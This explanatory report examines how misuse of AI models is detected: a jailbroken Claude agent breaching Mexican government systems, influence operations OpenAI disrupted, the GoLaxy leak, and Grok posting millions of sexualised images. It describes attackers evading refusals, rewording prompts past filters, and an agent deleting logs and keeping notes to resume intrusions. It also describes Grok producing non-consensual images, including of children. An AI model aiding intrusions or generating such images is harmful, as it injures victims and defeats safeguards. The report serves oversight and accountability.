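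### What Anthropic and OpenAI knew

An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It is not publicly known when Anthropic banned the accounts or whether it had noticed anything before Gambit did. In April, VPNCentral looked for a statement about the case on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and found none. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, but its section on hacking does not describe the Mexican campaign.

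The representative's account suggests that Gambit's findings prompted Anthropic to act. The effect of the bans is less clear. They may have ended the campaign if Anthropic banned the accounts by mid-February. But if Gambit found the logs only in late February and Anthropic acted after that, the attackers had already finished.

Claude refused some of the attacker's requests, even after the campaign was under way. But a model can refuse a request without any employee finding out, and Anthropic has not said whether these refusals raised an alert. Just a month before the campaign began, Anthropic announced that it had improved its classifiers for hacking and was developing systems to detect autonomous attacks early. If it knew nothing until Gambit contacted it, the improved monitoring had missed more than a thousand prompts, many of them about live break-ins. The representative told Bloomberg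 that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, included probes that could disrupt misuse.

OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply. It also said it had banned the accounts and valued "the outreach from Gambit Security". It did not make clear whether it had identified the attempts before or after that outreach.

The claim that OpenAI's tools refused is hard to reconcile with the evidence from the attacker's files. According to Gambit, ChatGPT advised the hacker on how to move through networks and which login details would open particular systems. Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed stolen data and written structured reports in Spanish. The models may have refused openly malicious requests while accepting others that looked like ordinary data analysis, which would explain the reports but not the advice on moving through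 networks.

Gambit was the first to disclose the attacks publicly. Its findings apparently led Anthropic to act, and may have led OpenAI to act too. Who detected the attacks first is less certain, because Trend Micro may have noticed them earlier and neither AI company has said when its systems first flagged the accounts.

### The denials from Mexico

Several of the supposed victims said they had found no break-in. The tax authority told Bloomberg it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of one. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's state government denied a breach of its systems and said only federal networks had been affected.

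Monterrey's water utility said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025. This is consistent with Dragos's account, which dates the break-in to January 2026. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. It concluded that the attacker got into the utility's office network, then tried and failed to reach the systems that control its equipment.

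The tax authority's clean logs are weak evidence that nothing happened. The recovered conversations show that the attacker asked Claude to delete logs and command histories, but not whether anyone deleted the tax authority's records. An intruder who logs in with an employee's password can also look like that employee in the logs. Hackers have also contradicted an official denial in Mexico before. According to CloudSEK, another security firm, the state government of Oaxaca denied a breach in 2024, and the hackers then put their own image on its official website.

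Gambit had an interest in making the attack sound serious. It published its findings on the day it announced its public launch and $61 million in funding. An early version of the Bloomberg article, reprinted by Claims Journal, appeared before the tax authority had commented.

Trend Micro provides the best support for Gambit's account because it found the attackers' server independently. Dragos worked from files that Gambit supplied, so it offers a second opinion on the same evidence. Together, their findings make it hard to believe that the campaign was invented or that Claude played no part in it. They give much less support to the claim about 195 million tax records, because neither firm published its own count.

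Incident databases have handled the dispute differently. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated explanation, classifies the breach as real harm despite the denials. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic's Claude Was Reportedly Jailbroken To Allegedly Help Steal Sensitive Mexican Government* (2026) is worded more cautiously. It dates the incident to 1 December 2025, which its editors describe as an approximation. Calculating the detection lag from that date would add almost four weeks to it.

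### Evidence on the attacker's server and in the provider's records

AI agents can leave unusually detailed evidence on an attacker's machines. In the Mexican campaign, a command-line program sent the attackers' prompts to Claude and carried out the commands that came back. Trend Micro found that the attackers kept a folder for each victim, in which the agent recorded what it had done and learned. These notes let the agent resume unfinished work in a later session, and gave investigators a history of the attack once the attackers' server was open to outsiders.

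Such a server can hold the hacking scripts, stolen files and conversations with several companies' models. Gambit could therefore see how the attackers combined Claude with GPT-4.1, while Anthropic and OpenAI each had direct records only of how their own models were used. The attackers' files can also show whether a script worked or a theft succeeded, which a provider may know only from the user's messages or the model's output.

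Other investigators have made similar discoveries:

- OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a hijacked server whose owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine.
- The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes an open server from an operation that used Claude Code, scanned millions of targets and successfully exploited more than 900.
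- *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) draws on an open directory that researchers found in June 2026. They notified the victims and national response teams a week before publishing.

This kind of detection depends on attackers making mistakes, so it is more likely to catch careless criminals than a disciplined intelligence service. It can also come late, when the stolen data is already on the server.

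A provider can examine its own records without waiting for such a mistake. If it stores conversations, it can read even sessions that the attacker has deleted locally. The records may also help identify the people involved. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking hacking group that included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

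Outsiders know far less about the attackers in the Mexican campaign. Gambit named no group and did not think a foreign government was involved. Published reports disagree on whether there was one hacker or several. Anthropic and OpenAI may have account details that would help settle this, but they have not published any.

A provider's records can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic found that a French-speaking hacker had spent a month attacking political organisations in Europe with stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paying customer's account. The activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners. An investigator with access to the hacker's server might have seen at once that the keys were stolen.

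Banning accounts may not stop a determined group for long. From April to June 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had announced their bans, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, tracked a related campaign against organisations in Mexico and Ecuador. Nobody has shown that the same people ran both campaigns. These attackers ran NextChat, which lets users switch between different companies' models, on a server that they too had left open to the internet.

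## Covert influence operations found by OpenAI and through a leak

A covert influence operation tries to change public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Outsiders can often see its posts but may have no reason to connect them, while an AI provider can sometimes trace them to a single user. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. OpenAI's investigators searched for the text and found six of the tweets on X, each posted by a different account that declared no connection to Rybar. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57.

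Matching is harder when operators change the text before they publish it. In an Iranian case, OpenAI used its own models to compare the meaning of a generated article with that of a published one, and concluded that the published article was very probably a rewrite. Matching is impossible when operators write their propaganda without the provider's model. Much of what OpenAI learned in 2026 came instead from reports that operators used ChatGPT to write or edit for their superiors.

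### Status reports from a Chinese police campaign

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included negative comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

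OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement but did not explain how it identified the person's employer. The user also had ChatGPT edit regular reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. According to one draft, 300 people in a single province worked on these operations. According to others, there were similar teams elsewhere, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics. Outsiders might find some of the accounts, but would need a leak to get the staffing figures.

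The investigators then looked for public traces of what the user had described. The report on Takaichi mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". They found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes attacking her. Many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. The ChatGPT user had also reported attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. One X account that used the hashtag had spent a few days in January 2025 insulting both.

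Another draft described a hoax in which operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the hoax in October 2023, about two years before OpenAI investigated the account. The draft added an apparent admission of who had done it.

OpenAI could not check all of the user's claims. For example, the user said operators had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, which would leave no trace online. People who write reports for their bosses also have a reason to exaggerate. But this user recorded some poor results too, including that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms got over 300 shares or comments. The YouTube videos about Takaichi that OpenAI found had four views at most.

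The memes and posts the investigators found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, run on local machines. OpenAI learned about the wider operation because one participant used ChatGPT as an editor.

OpenAI banned the account and described it publicly in February 2026. Its investigators were checking the YouTube videos by 28 November 2025, about six weeks after the user asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign, so they probably noticed the user fairly quickly. The harassment had been going on since at least 2023. OpenAI has not said what drew its attention to the account, or whether ChatGPT's refusal triggered an alert.

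### A think tank made of copied articles

The International Burke Institute describes itself as an expert community based in Israel, and in July 2026 its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had written the posts.

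Only OpenAI could see those instructions, but anyone could read the institute's website. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong name. The site credited a migration article by Kate Hooper and two colleagues to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

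A curious reader could have found those mistakes without OpenAI's help, and might have concluded that the institute was a fraud and that its author spoke a Slavic language. The prompts were much stronger evidence of a Russian connection. They also tied the institute to Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, because one user had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen of them and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

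The operators used ChatGPT mainly for short promotional posts, few of which attracted many readers. It did not write the articles on the website, or the country reports based on the institute's "sovereignty index", which presented Russia favourably. Banning the accounts made promotion harder but could not take down the website. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI did not establish whether they knew about the operators in Russia.

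OpenAI made the campaign public in August 2026, about 18 months after someone registered the website. As far as OpenAI knew, nobody had reported on the campaign before. OpenAI says the case began as an investigation into AI-generated social media posts, but it doesn't say who or what led it to those posts.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America, which the company named Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, which it named Bogus Bylines.

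NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes one of the memos that Russian operators wrote to their superiors with ChatGPT. In it, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

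OpenAI compared the memo with press coverage. The Peruvian outlet Extra had reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish article about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entry. Because a politician had responded in public, OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which rates the reach of influence operations from 1 to 6. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had never disrupted an operation at that level.

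The press reports confirm that an event took place, but not that the operators' email caused it. That link is uncertain because OpenAI found that the same people had falsely taken credit for other events. Still, readers of the Peruvian story alone would have had little reason to suspect Russia.

The memos also described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have run it through an invented person called Mia Clark. They hired local researchers, who seem not to have known whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was apparently the researchers' own work and not AI-generated. Searching for machine-written text would therefore have been a poor way to find it.

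The operators used ChatGPT for some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A few spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, so outsiders had already noticed some of the falsehoods before OpenAI linked them to Russia. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

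ChatGPT was much more central to the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets. It is unclear from published descriptions of the case who wrote the first drafts. An editor who received a pitch saw one unknown freelancer, while OpenAI could see accounts preparing work for all seven. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, the month it announced the bans. OpenAI thought the operators were probably working for hire, but could not identify them.

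OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters soon identified some of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in the Middle East Monitor, which then took down the author pages. NPR identified posts in the community section of Daily Kos. *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, Langmoen's piece for the broadcaster RFE/RL, looks into one of the personas.

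### How OpenAI's cases began

OpenAI's reports seldom make clear whether its own monitoring raised the first alarm. Six that OpenAI published between June 2025 and August 2026 describe 28 cases, and this is how each of them explains the starting point:

| OpenAI report | Cases | Stated starting point |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | One found by OpenAI's own detection process; one tip from Meta; one scam text sent to an OpenAI investigator; one that OpenAI "detected", with no further detail; six not given |
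| October 2025 | 7 | None given |
| February 2026 | 7 | One tip from Meta; six not given |
| June 2026 | 2 | None given |
| July 2026 | 1 | Tip from WhatsApp |
| August 2026 | 1 | AI-generated social media posts; who noticed them not given |

Of the 28 cases, OpenAI clearly credits one to its own monitoring. Three came from another company's tips and one from a lucky text message, and the accounts of two others are unclear. OpenAI doesn't say what led it to the remaining 21. It doesn't credit a journalist or independent researcher with the first lead in any of the 28.

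The case that OpenAI clearly credits to its own monitoring involved a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to write malware and hid it in a fake gaming tool. The developer opened a new account for each small improvement to the code and then abandoned the account, but OpenAI detected the activity through what it calls its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". No outsider could have linked the accounts, because the evidence connecting them was in OpenAI's sign-up and conversation records.

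An OpenAI investigator happened to receive a text from a job scam, probably run from Cambodia, that was messaging what looked like random British phone numbers. Any recipient might have noticed the scam, but the investigator could then search OpenAI's records for the people behind it. According to OpenAI, another scam network made the same mistake with American numbers a few months later.

The reports don't show that tips start three times as many cases as monitoring does, because a company has good reason to thank a partner by name and less reason to mention its own monitoring, which readers will assume anyway. OpenAI's monitoring could account for as few as one of the 28 cases (about 4%) or as many as 24 (86%), depending on how many of the unexplained and unclear cases it found itself, which can't be determined from the reports.

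The count has other weaknesses. It leaves out OpenAI's reports from before June 2025 and the two operations of October 2026. Some entries combine several groups. The scam section of the October 2025 report, for example, covers networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it doesn't always choose them by impact. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns that drew almost no audience. One criticised the construction of AI data centres, and the other was linked to accounts that claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, which OpenAI says is false.

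Outside research may have played a part even when a report does not credit it. Some of the websites in OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), about an Iranian campaign, had already appeared in a Microsoft report. Outsiders can also publish first when a provider acts without announcing it. In 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Chinese network that was smearing the Philippine president, but the network kept posting on X. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found part of the network there and reported on it in August, apparently after the bans but before OpenAI described the case in October.

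### Tips between companies

All three credited tips came from Meta or its subsidiary WhatsApp. This makes sense because influence operations and scams often write their messages with one company's product and deliver them with another's. Meta can see who manages a Facebook Page and which accounts work together, while OpenAI can see the drafts and the instructions used to produce them.

In the February 2026 case, a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote articles for African audiences that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Some of the user's work appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets. Meta banned the Pages, and OpenAI found the user's account after a tip from Meta. In the account, OpenAI could read corrections in Russian that the user attributed to a manager, and a statement that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize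 was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team.

The same operation had articles on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. An online report had already concluded that no such person existed. In checks that anyone could have done, OpenAI's investigators searched Norwegian library and research records, found no trace of him, and matched his photograph to a St Petersburg law student's profile.

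OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the tip about the Cambodian scam led to a ban on a group that combined investment, romance and gambling fraud with impersonation of the police. OpenAI also shares what it learns with others. After it did so in the Storm-2035 case, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account involved had an Iranian connection. In the malware case, OpenAI worked with the company hosting the code to remove it.

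A tip from Meta counts as outside detection, and it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had not yet led to an investigation of those accounts. But Meta works from private account records that no reporter has, so its tips are little evidence of how well journalists or open-source investigators would detect such operations. The tips also depend on operators using the services of companies that share information with each other.

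### The GoLaxy papers

In August 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson wrote in the New York Times about roughly 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents described a system called GoPro that collected social media data, profiled individuals and produced messages for realistic fake personas to send. The system reportedly used a model from DeepSeek rather than an American one. GoLaxy had gathered material on 117 members of the US Congress, and the documents linked it to campaigns around Hong Kong's national security law in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024.

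The newspaper reported that the leaker appeared to be an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions. GoLaxy denied the allegations, but after the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work for the government from its website. The removals and the company's known ties to the state lend the leaked documents some support, but they don't establish that every document is authentic. A company could also remove such references in response to a partly false story.

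Even genuine documents can be misleading, because a company that wants government contracts has reason to exaggerate what its product can do, much as the operators in Latin America claimed credit for other people's events. The profiles of American politicians also did not prove that there was a campaign against them. To confirm that GoLaxy's system worked as described, investigators would need to match the documents to particular accounts and posts, as OpenAI did with the hashtag about Takaichi.

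If GoLaxy used only DeepSeek's model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not have found the system by searching their own customers' prompts. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so GoLaxy could have run its own copy, and in that case DeepSeek could not have found the system that way either. American social media companies might have spotted the fake personas, but a fake account does not show which company built it or what model wrote its posts.

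OpenAI has occasionally found partial evidence of similar projects. In 2025 it banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the system, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built it. The data-centre campaign of June 2026 probably came from a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments and had a similar business to GoLaxy's. OpenAI could see the company's work reports because the company's staff had put them into ChatGPT.

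If the leaker was an employee, someone inside GoLaxy recognised the misuse first, but nobody has published the date. The Vanderbilt researchers and the New York Times told the public. If the company's work in Hong Kong began in 2020, this public disclosure came about five years later. No provider closed an account in response, and with a privately run model there may have been none to close.

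## Sexualised images made with Grok

From late December 2025, large numbers of users asked Grok to alter photos of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. Users can tag Grok's X account under someone else's photo and ask for a change. Grok posts the altered picture publicly, so people could see the misuse without a leak.

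X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, so much of this was misuse under its own rules. Some of it may also have been criminal. In Britain, for example, sharing intimate images of people without their consent is illegal.

### From the first complaints to the restrictions

Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-made images, described the problem on 31 December in *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025). It traces the trend to adult performers who, a few days earlier, had asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising. Other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had shown no sign of agreeing, and people were already complaining about it on X.

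X introduced a feature for altering photos on 29 December, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply.

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), published on 2 January, reports on a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself in a red dress. When she saw users asking Grok to strip her to a bikini, she assumed it would refuse. Nearly naked pictures of her soon circulated, and when she protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones.

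xAI had answered an earlier question from Reuters, about sexualised images of children, with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Some of the first apparent admissions came from the chatbot. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post in which Grok said "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were fixing them. Grok also "apologised" for a picture of two young girls that it had made on 28 December, but, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) points out, a user had asked it to write the apology. Such posts are poor evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or was doing.

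Governments reacted within days. By 2 January, French ministers had reported X to prosecutors and India's IT ministry had written to the company. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026), published on 6 January, found that X seemed to be blocking some prompts but that users were getting around this by rewording them.

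On 8 January (some reports say 9 January), X began letting only paying users generate images through Grok's account. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions and said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

### How a sample became an estimate of three million

On 22 January, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, published separate estimates of the number of images.

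CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. According to CCDH's results table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised. In 101 of those, the person was probably a child.

To estimate the totals, CCDH assumed that the sample was typical of all the images. Its published totals imply that there were about 4.62 million images altogether, so each image in the sample stood for about 231 on X:

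- 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images
- 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

CCDH gave the totals as 3,002,712 overall and 23,338 for children, which look more exact than a sample can justify. For a share of 65% in a random sample of 20,000, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. That is roughly 30,000 images either way, which is small next to three million. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 images. A similar calculation gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

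Mistakes in classifying the images could matter more. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify them, and that people checked the images of children. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of sexualised images it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 95%. If both shares were 95%, the missed images and false alarms would cancel out and the total would be about right. But a model that caught 99% of sexualised images and was right in 91% of its flags would also score about 95%, and its total would be almost 9% too high. In that case, the estimate of three million would be about 240,000 too high.

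CCDH's figure of three million is an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims or of non-consensual images. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This includes fairly ordinary bikini pictures and pictures that adult performers requested of themselves. AFP noted that CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without the consent of the people in them.

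### The New York Times and AI Forensics

For *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used a much larger collection of 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, and another judged whether they were sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women. Tweet Binder, an analytics company, supplied a total of 4.4 million Grok images for the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. At 41%, about 1.8 million of those would be sexualised images of women.

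The two estimates are closer than they look, because CCDH also counted images of men and children. The Independent reports that almost two million of the three million images in CCDH's estimate showed women.

Conger and colleagues also found that Grok had posted only 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts. If their totals and CCDH's are comparable, between 120,000 and 220,000 of those came on 29 and 30 December. This would mean that use jumped when the editing feature arrived, and that Musk's picture made an existing surge much bigger.

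An earlier study, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covered the days when the trend began. It analysed 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini model identified the images that showed people and classified each person by apparent age, apparent gender and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. It classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions, but a sample that small could easily miss an error of several percentage points.

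Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but not all of these were sexualised. Bouchaud examined them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. CCDH found more than three times as many in a sample of the same size, but it defined sexualised images more broadly, and most of the period it covered fell after the surge in use. Judging age from appearance is also unreliable for older teenagers.

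Bouchaud did not claim that the collection was complete or that the results held beyond it, so AI Forensics has no total to compare with CCDH's. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images. It found that 72% concerned images of women, and that 98% of those were sexualised. The sample contained only abusive requests, so it can't show how common such requests were.

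Simpler counts gave very different results. Copyleaks looked through Grok's public photo tab on 31 December and saw about one apparently non-consensual sexualised image a minute. Reuters counted 102 requests for bikini edits in ten minutes on 2 January. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

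| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Sexualised images with no clear sign of consent | 1 |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests for bikini edits | 10 |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 112 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 139 |
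| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 190 |

Different definitions and the growth in use explain part of this range. Copyleaks called its review limited and its figure conservative. People who browse a fast stream by eye will probably miss most of the misuse, so early counts like these were better evidence that it existed than of its scale. Figures can also change as people repeat them. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives Oh's hourly figure of 6,700 as the total for 24 hours, which is 24 times too low.

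X and xAI did not answer the New York Times's request for comment, and X had no immediate comment for AFP. The companies were well placed to correct the estimates because they had the original photos, the prompts and records of who requested each edit, which could show how often people had asked for pictures of themselves. CCDH is a campaign group that Musk had sued over earlier research, which is a reason to examine its figures closely, but the newspaper's separate analysis supports the finding that the images numbered in the millions.

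### What the public images left out

Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok's account posted its pictures publicly. But most of the requests Reuters counted were gone within 90 minutes, so researchers who start collecting late may miss some of the misuse.

Outsiders could also check whether X's restrictions worked. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the proportion of revealing images on X had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the new rules but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X was slower to remove images Grok had already posted. According to South West Londoner, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

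The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found pictures there that were far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child abuse imagery, said people had used the app to make sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13. No outsider could take a random sample of what the app produced, so there is no comparable estimate for it. The fall in numbers on X therefore doesn't show how much of the misuse stopped and how much moved to the app.

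### How investigators trace private nudify apps

Long before the surge on X, people could use "nudify" apps and websites to make fake nude pictures from ordinary photos. These services usually deliver the picture only to the customer, so the victim may never learn of it. Because this also prevents researchers from counting the pictures, they study the services as businesses instead.

Ads are among the easiest traces of nudify services to find, because the services need customers and Meta keeps a searchable public library of the ads it runs. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports more than 25,000 ads for nudify tools on Meta's platforms that year. Ten leading sites together received over 10 million visits in October. These figures suggest the size of the market but don't show how many images were made, since a visitor may make none or dozens.

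Investigators can also examine a site's code to see which companies' services it uses. For *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Indicator reviewed 85 sites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and 53 used Google's sign-in system.

Payments can lead investigators to a site's owners, though owners often try to disguise the payments. According to CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*, the popular site ClothOff sent customers through "redirect" sites to trick online payment services. An investigator can follow those redirects and look up the business that takes the money in company registers. Domain registration and hosting records may then link the domain to other sites.

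Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) used such records to connect ClothOff and three similar services to a loose network of real companies and people. ClothOff's supposed chief executive was an AI-generated image. Such investigations take much longer than sampling public posts, and they can identify who profits without showing how many people a service has harmed.

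The owner of a nudify site has no reason to suspend customers for using it as intended. Investigators therefore often take their findings to the companies that supply the site with hosting, advertising or payments. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites the example of MrDeepFakes, a deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users, which shut down in May 2025 after an unnamed service provider permanently cut it off.

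App stores can at least make the tools harder to find. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that some apps had disappeared from the stores' search results by June 2026. But many services prepare for such measures. Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* describes backup websites and referral networks that keep the business going after Telegram removes a bot.

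### Did X fail to notice, or fail to act?

X users, including women whose pictures Grok had altered, were the first people known to have noticed the misuse, probably within a few days of its start. Nobody has established who complained first, but people complained in public posts, so the misuse became public almost as soon as it was noticed. Copyleaks and then the press brought it to a much wider audience.

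X and xAI knew about the problem by 2 January at the latest, so the delay after that was a failure to act. By then, xAI had replied to Reuters about the images of children, and Musk was responding to jokes about the bikini pictures with laughing emojis. X took about six more days to limit the feature to paying users and 12 to announce the broader restrictions. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so it probably posted about a million more before the first limit.

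In August 2025, civil society groups including the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had warned that xAI was close to unleashing "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". According to a CNN report cited by Indicator, Musk complained about restrictions on Grok's image and video tools at a meeting shortly before the surge.

X's own search for risks was weak as well. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under that law, and in one of them called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. xAI may have had nobody looking at the output when the surge began. But outside researchers were able to sort hundreds of thousands of images with ready-made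 AI models, so xAI could have done the same.

X could have refused requests to undress someone in another user's photo. This would have stopped many of the non-consensual edits and left performers free to alter their own pictures. Bouchaud found that when users tagged Grok in a reply, for any purpose, they were replying to someone else's post 97.5% of the time. X could argue that many of the pictures were legal, and Indicator doubts that the American law requiring platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images covers bikini pictures. X could also argue that some people had asked for pictures of themselves. Neither argument would excuse the sexualised images of children.

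X has not explained why it restricted the feature. The timing suggests outside pressure, since the first limit came within a day of Ofcom's deadline and the broader one two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. By then, X also faced user complaints, press coverage and pressure from several other governments, so it is impossible to say how much Ofcom contributed.

### Where the investigations stand

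Ofcom is still investigating whether X broke the law. In February 2026, it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover images that the standalone Grok service makes for a single user. Ofcom could therefore investigate the public images on X but not the private ones that outsiders had been unable to count.

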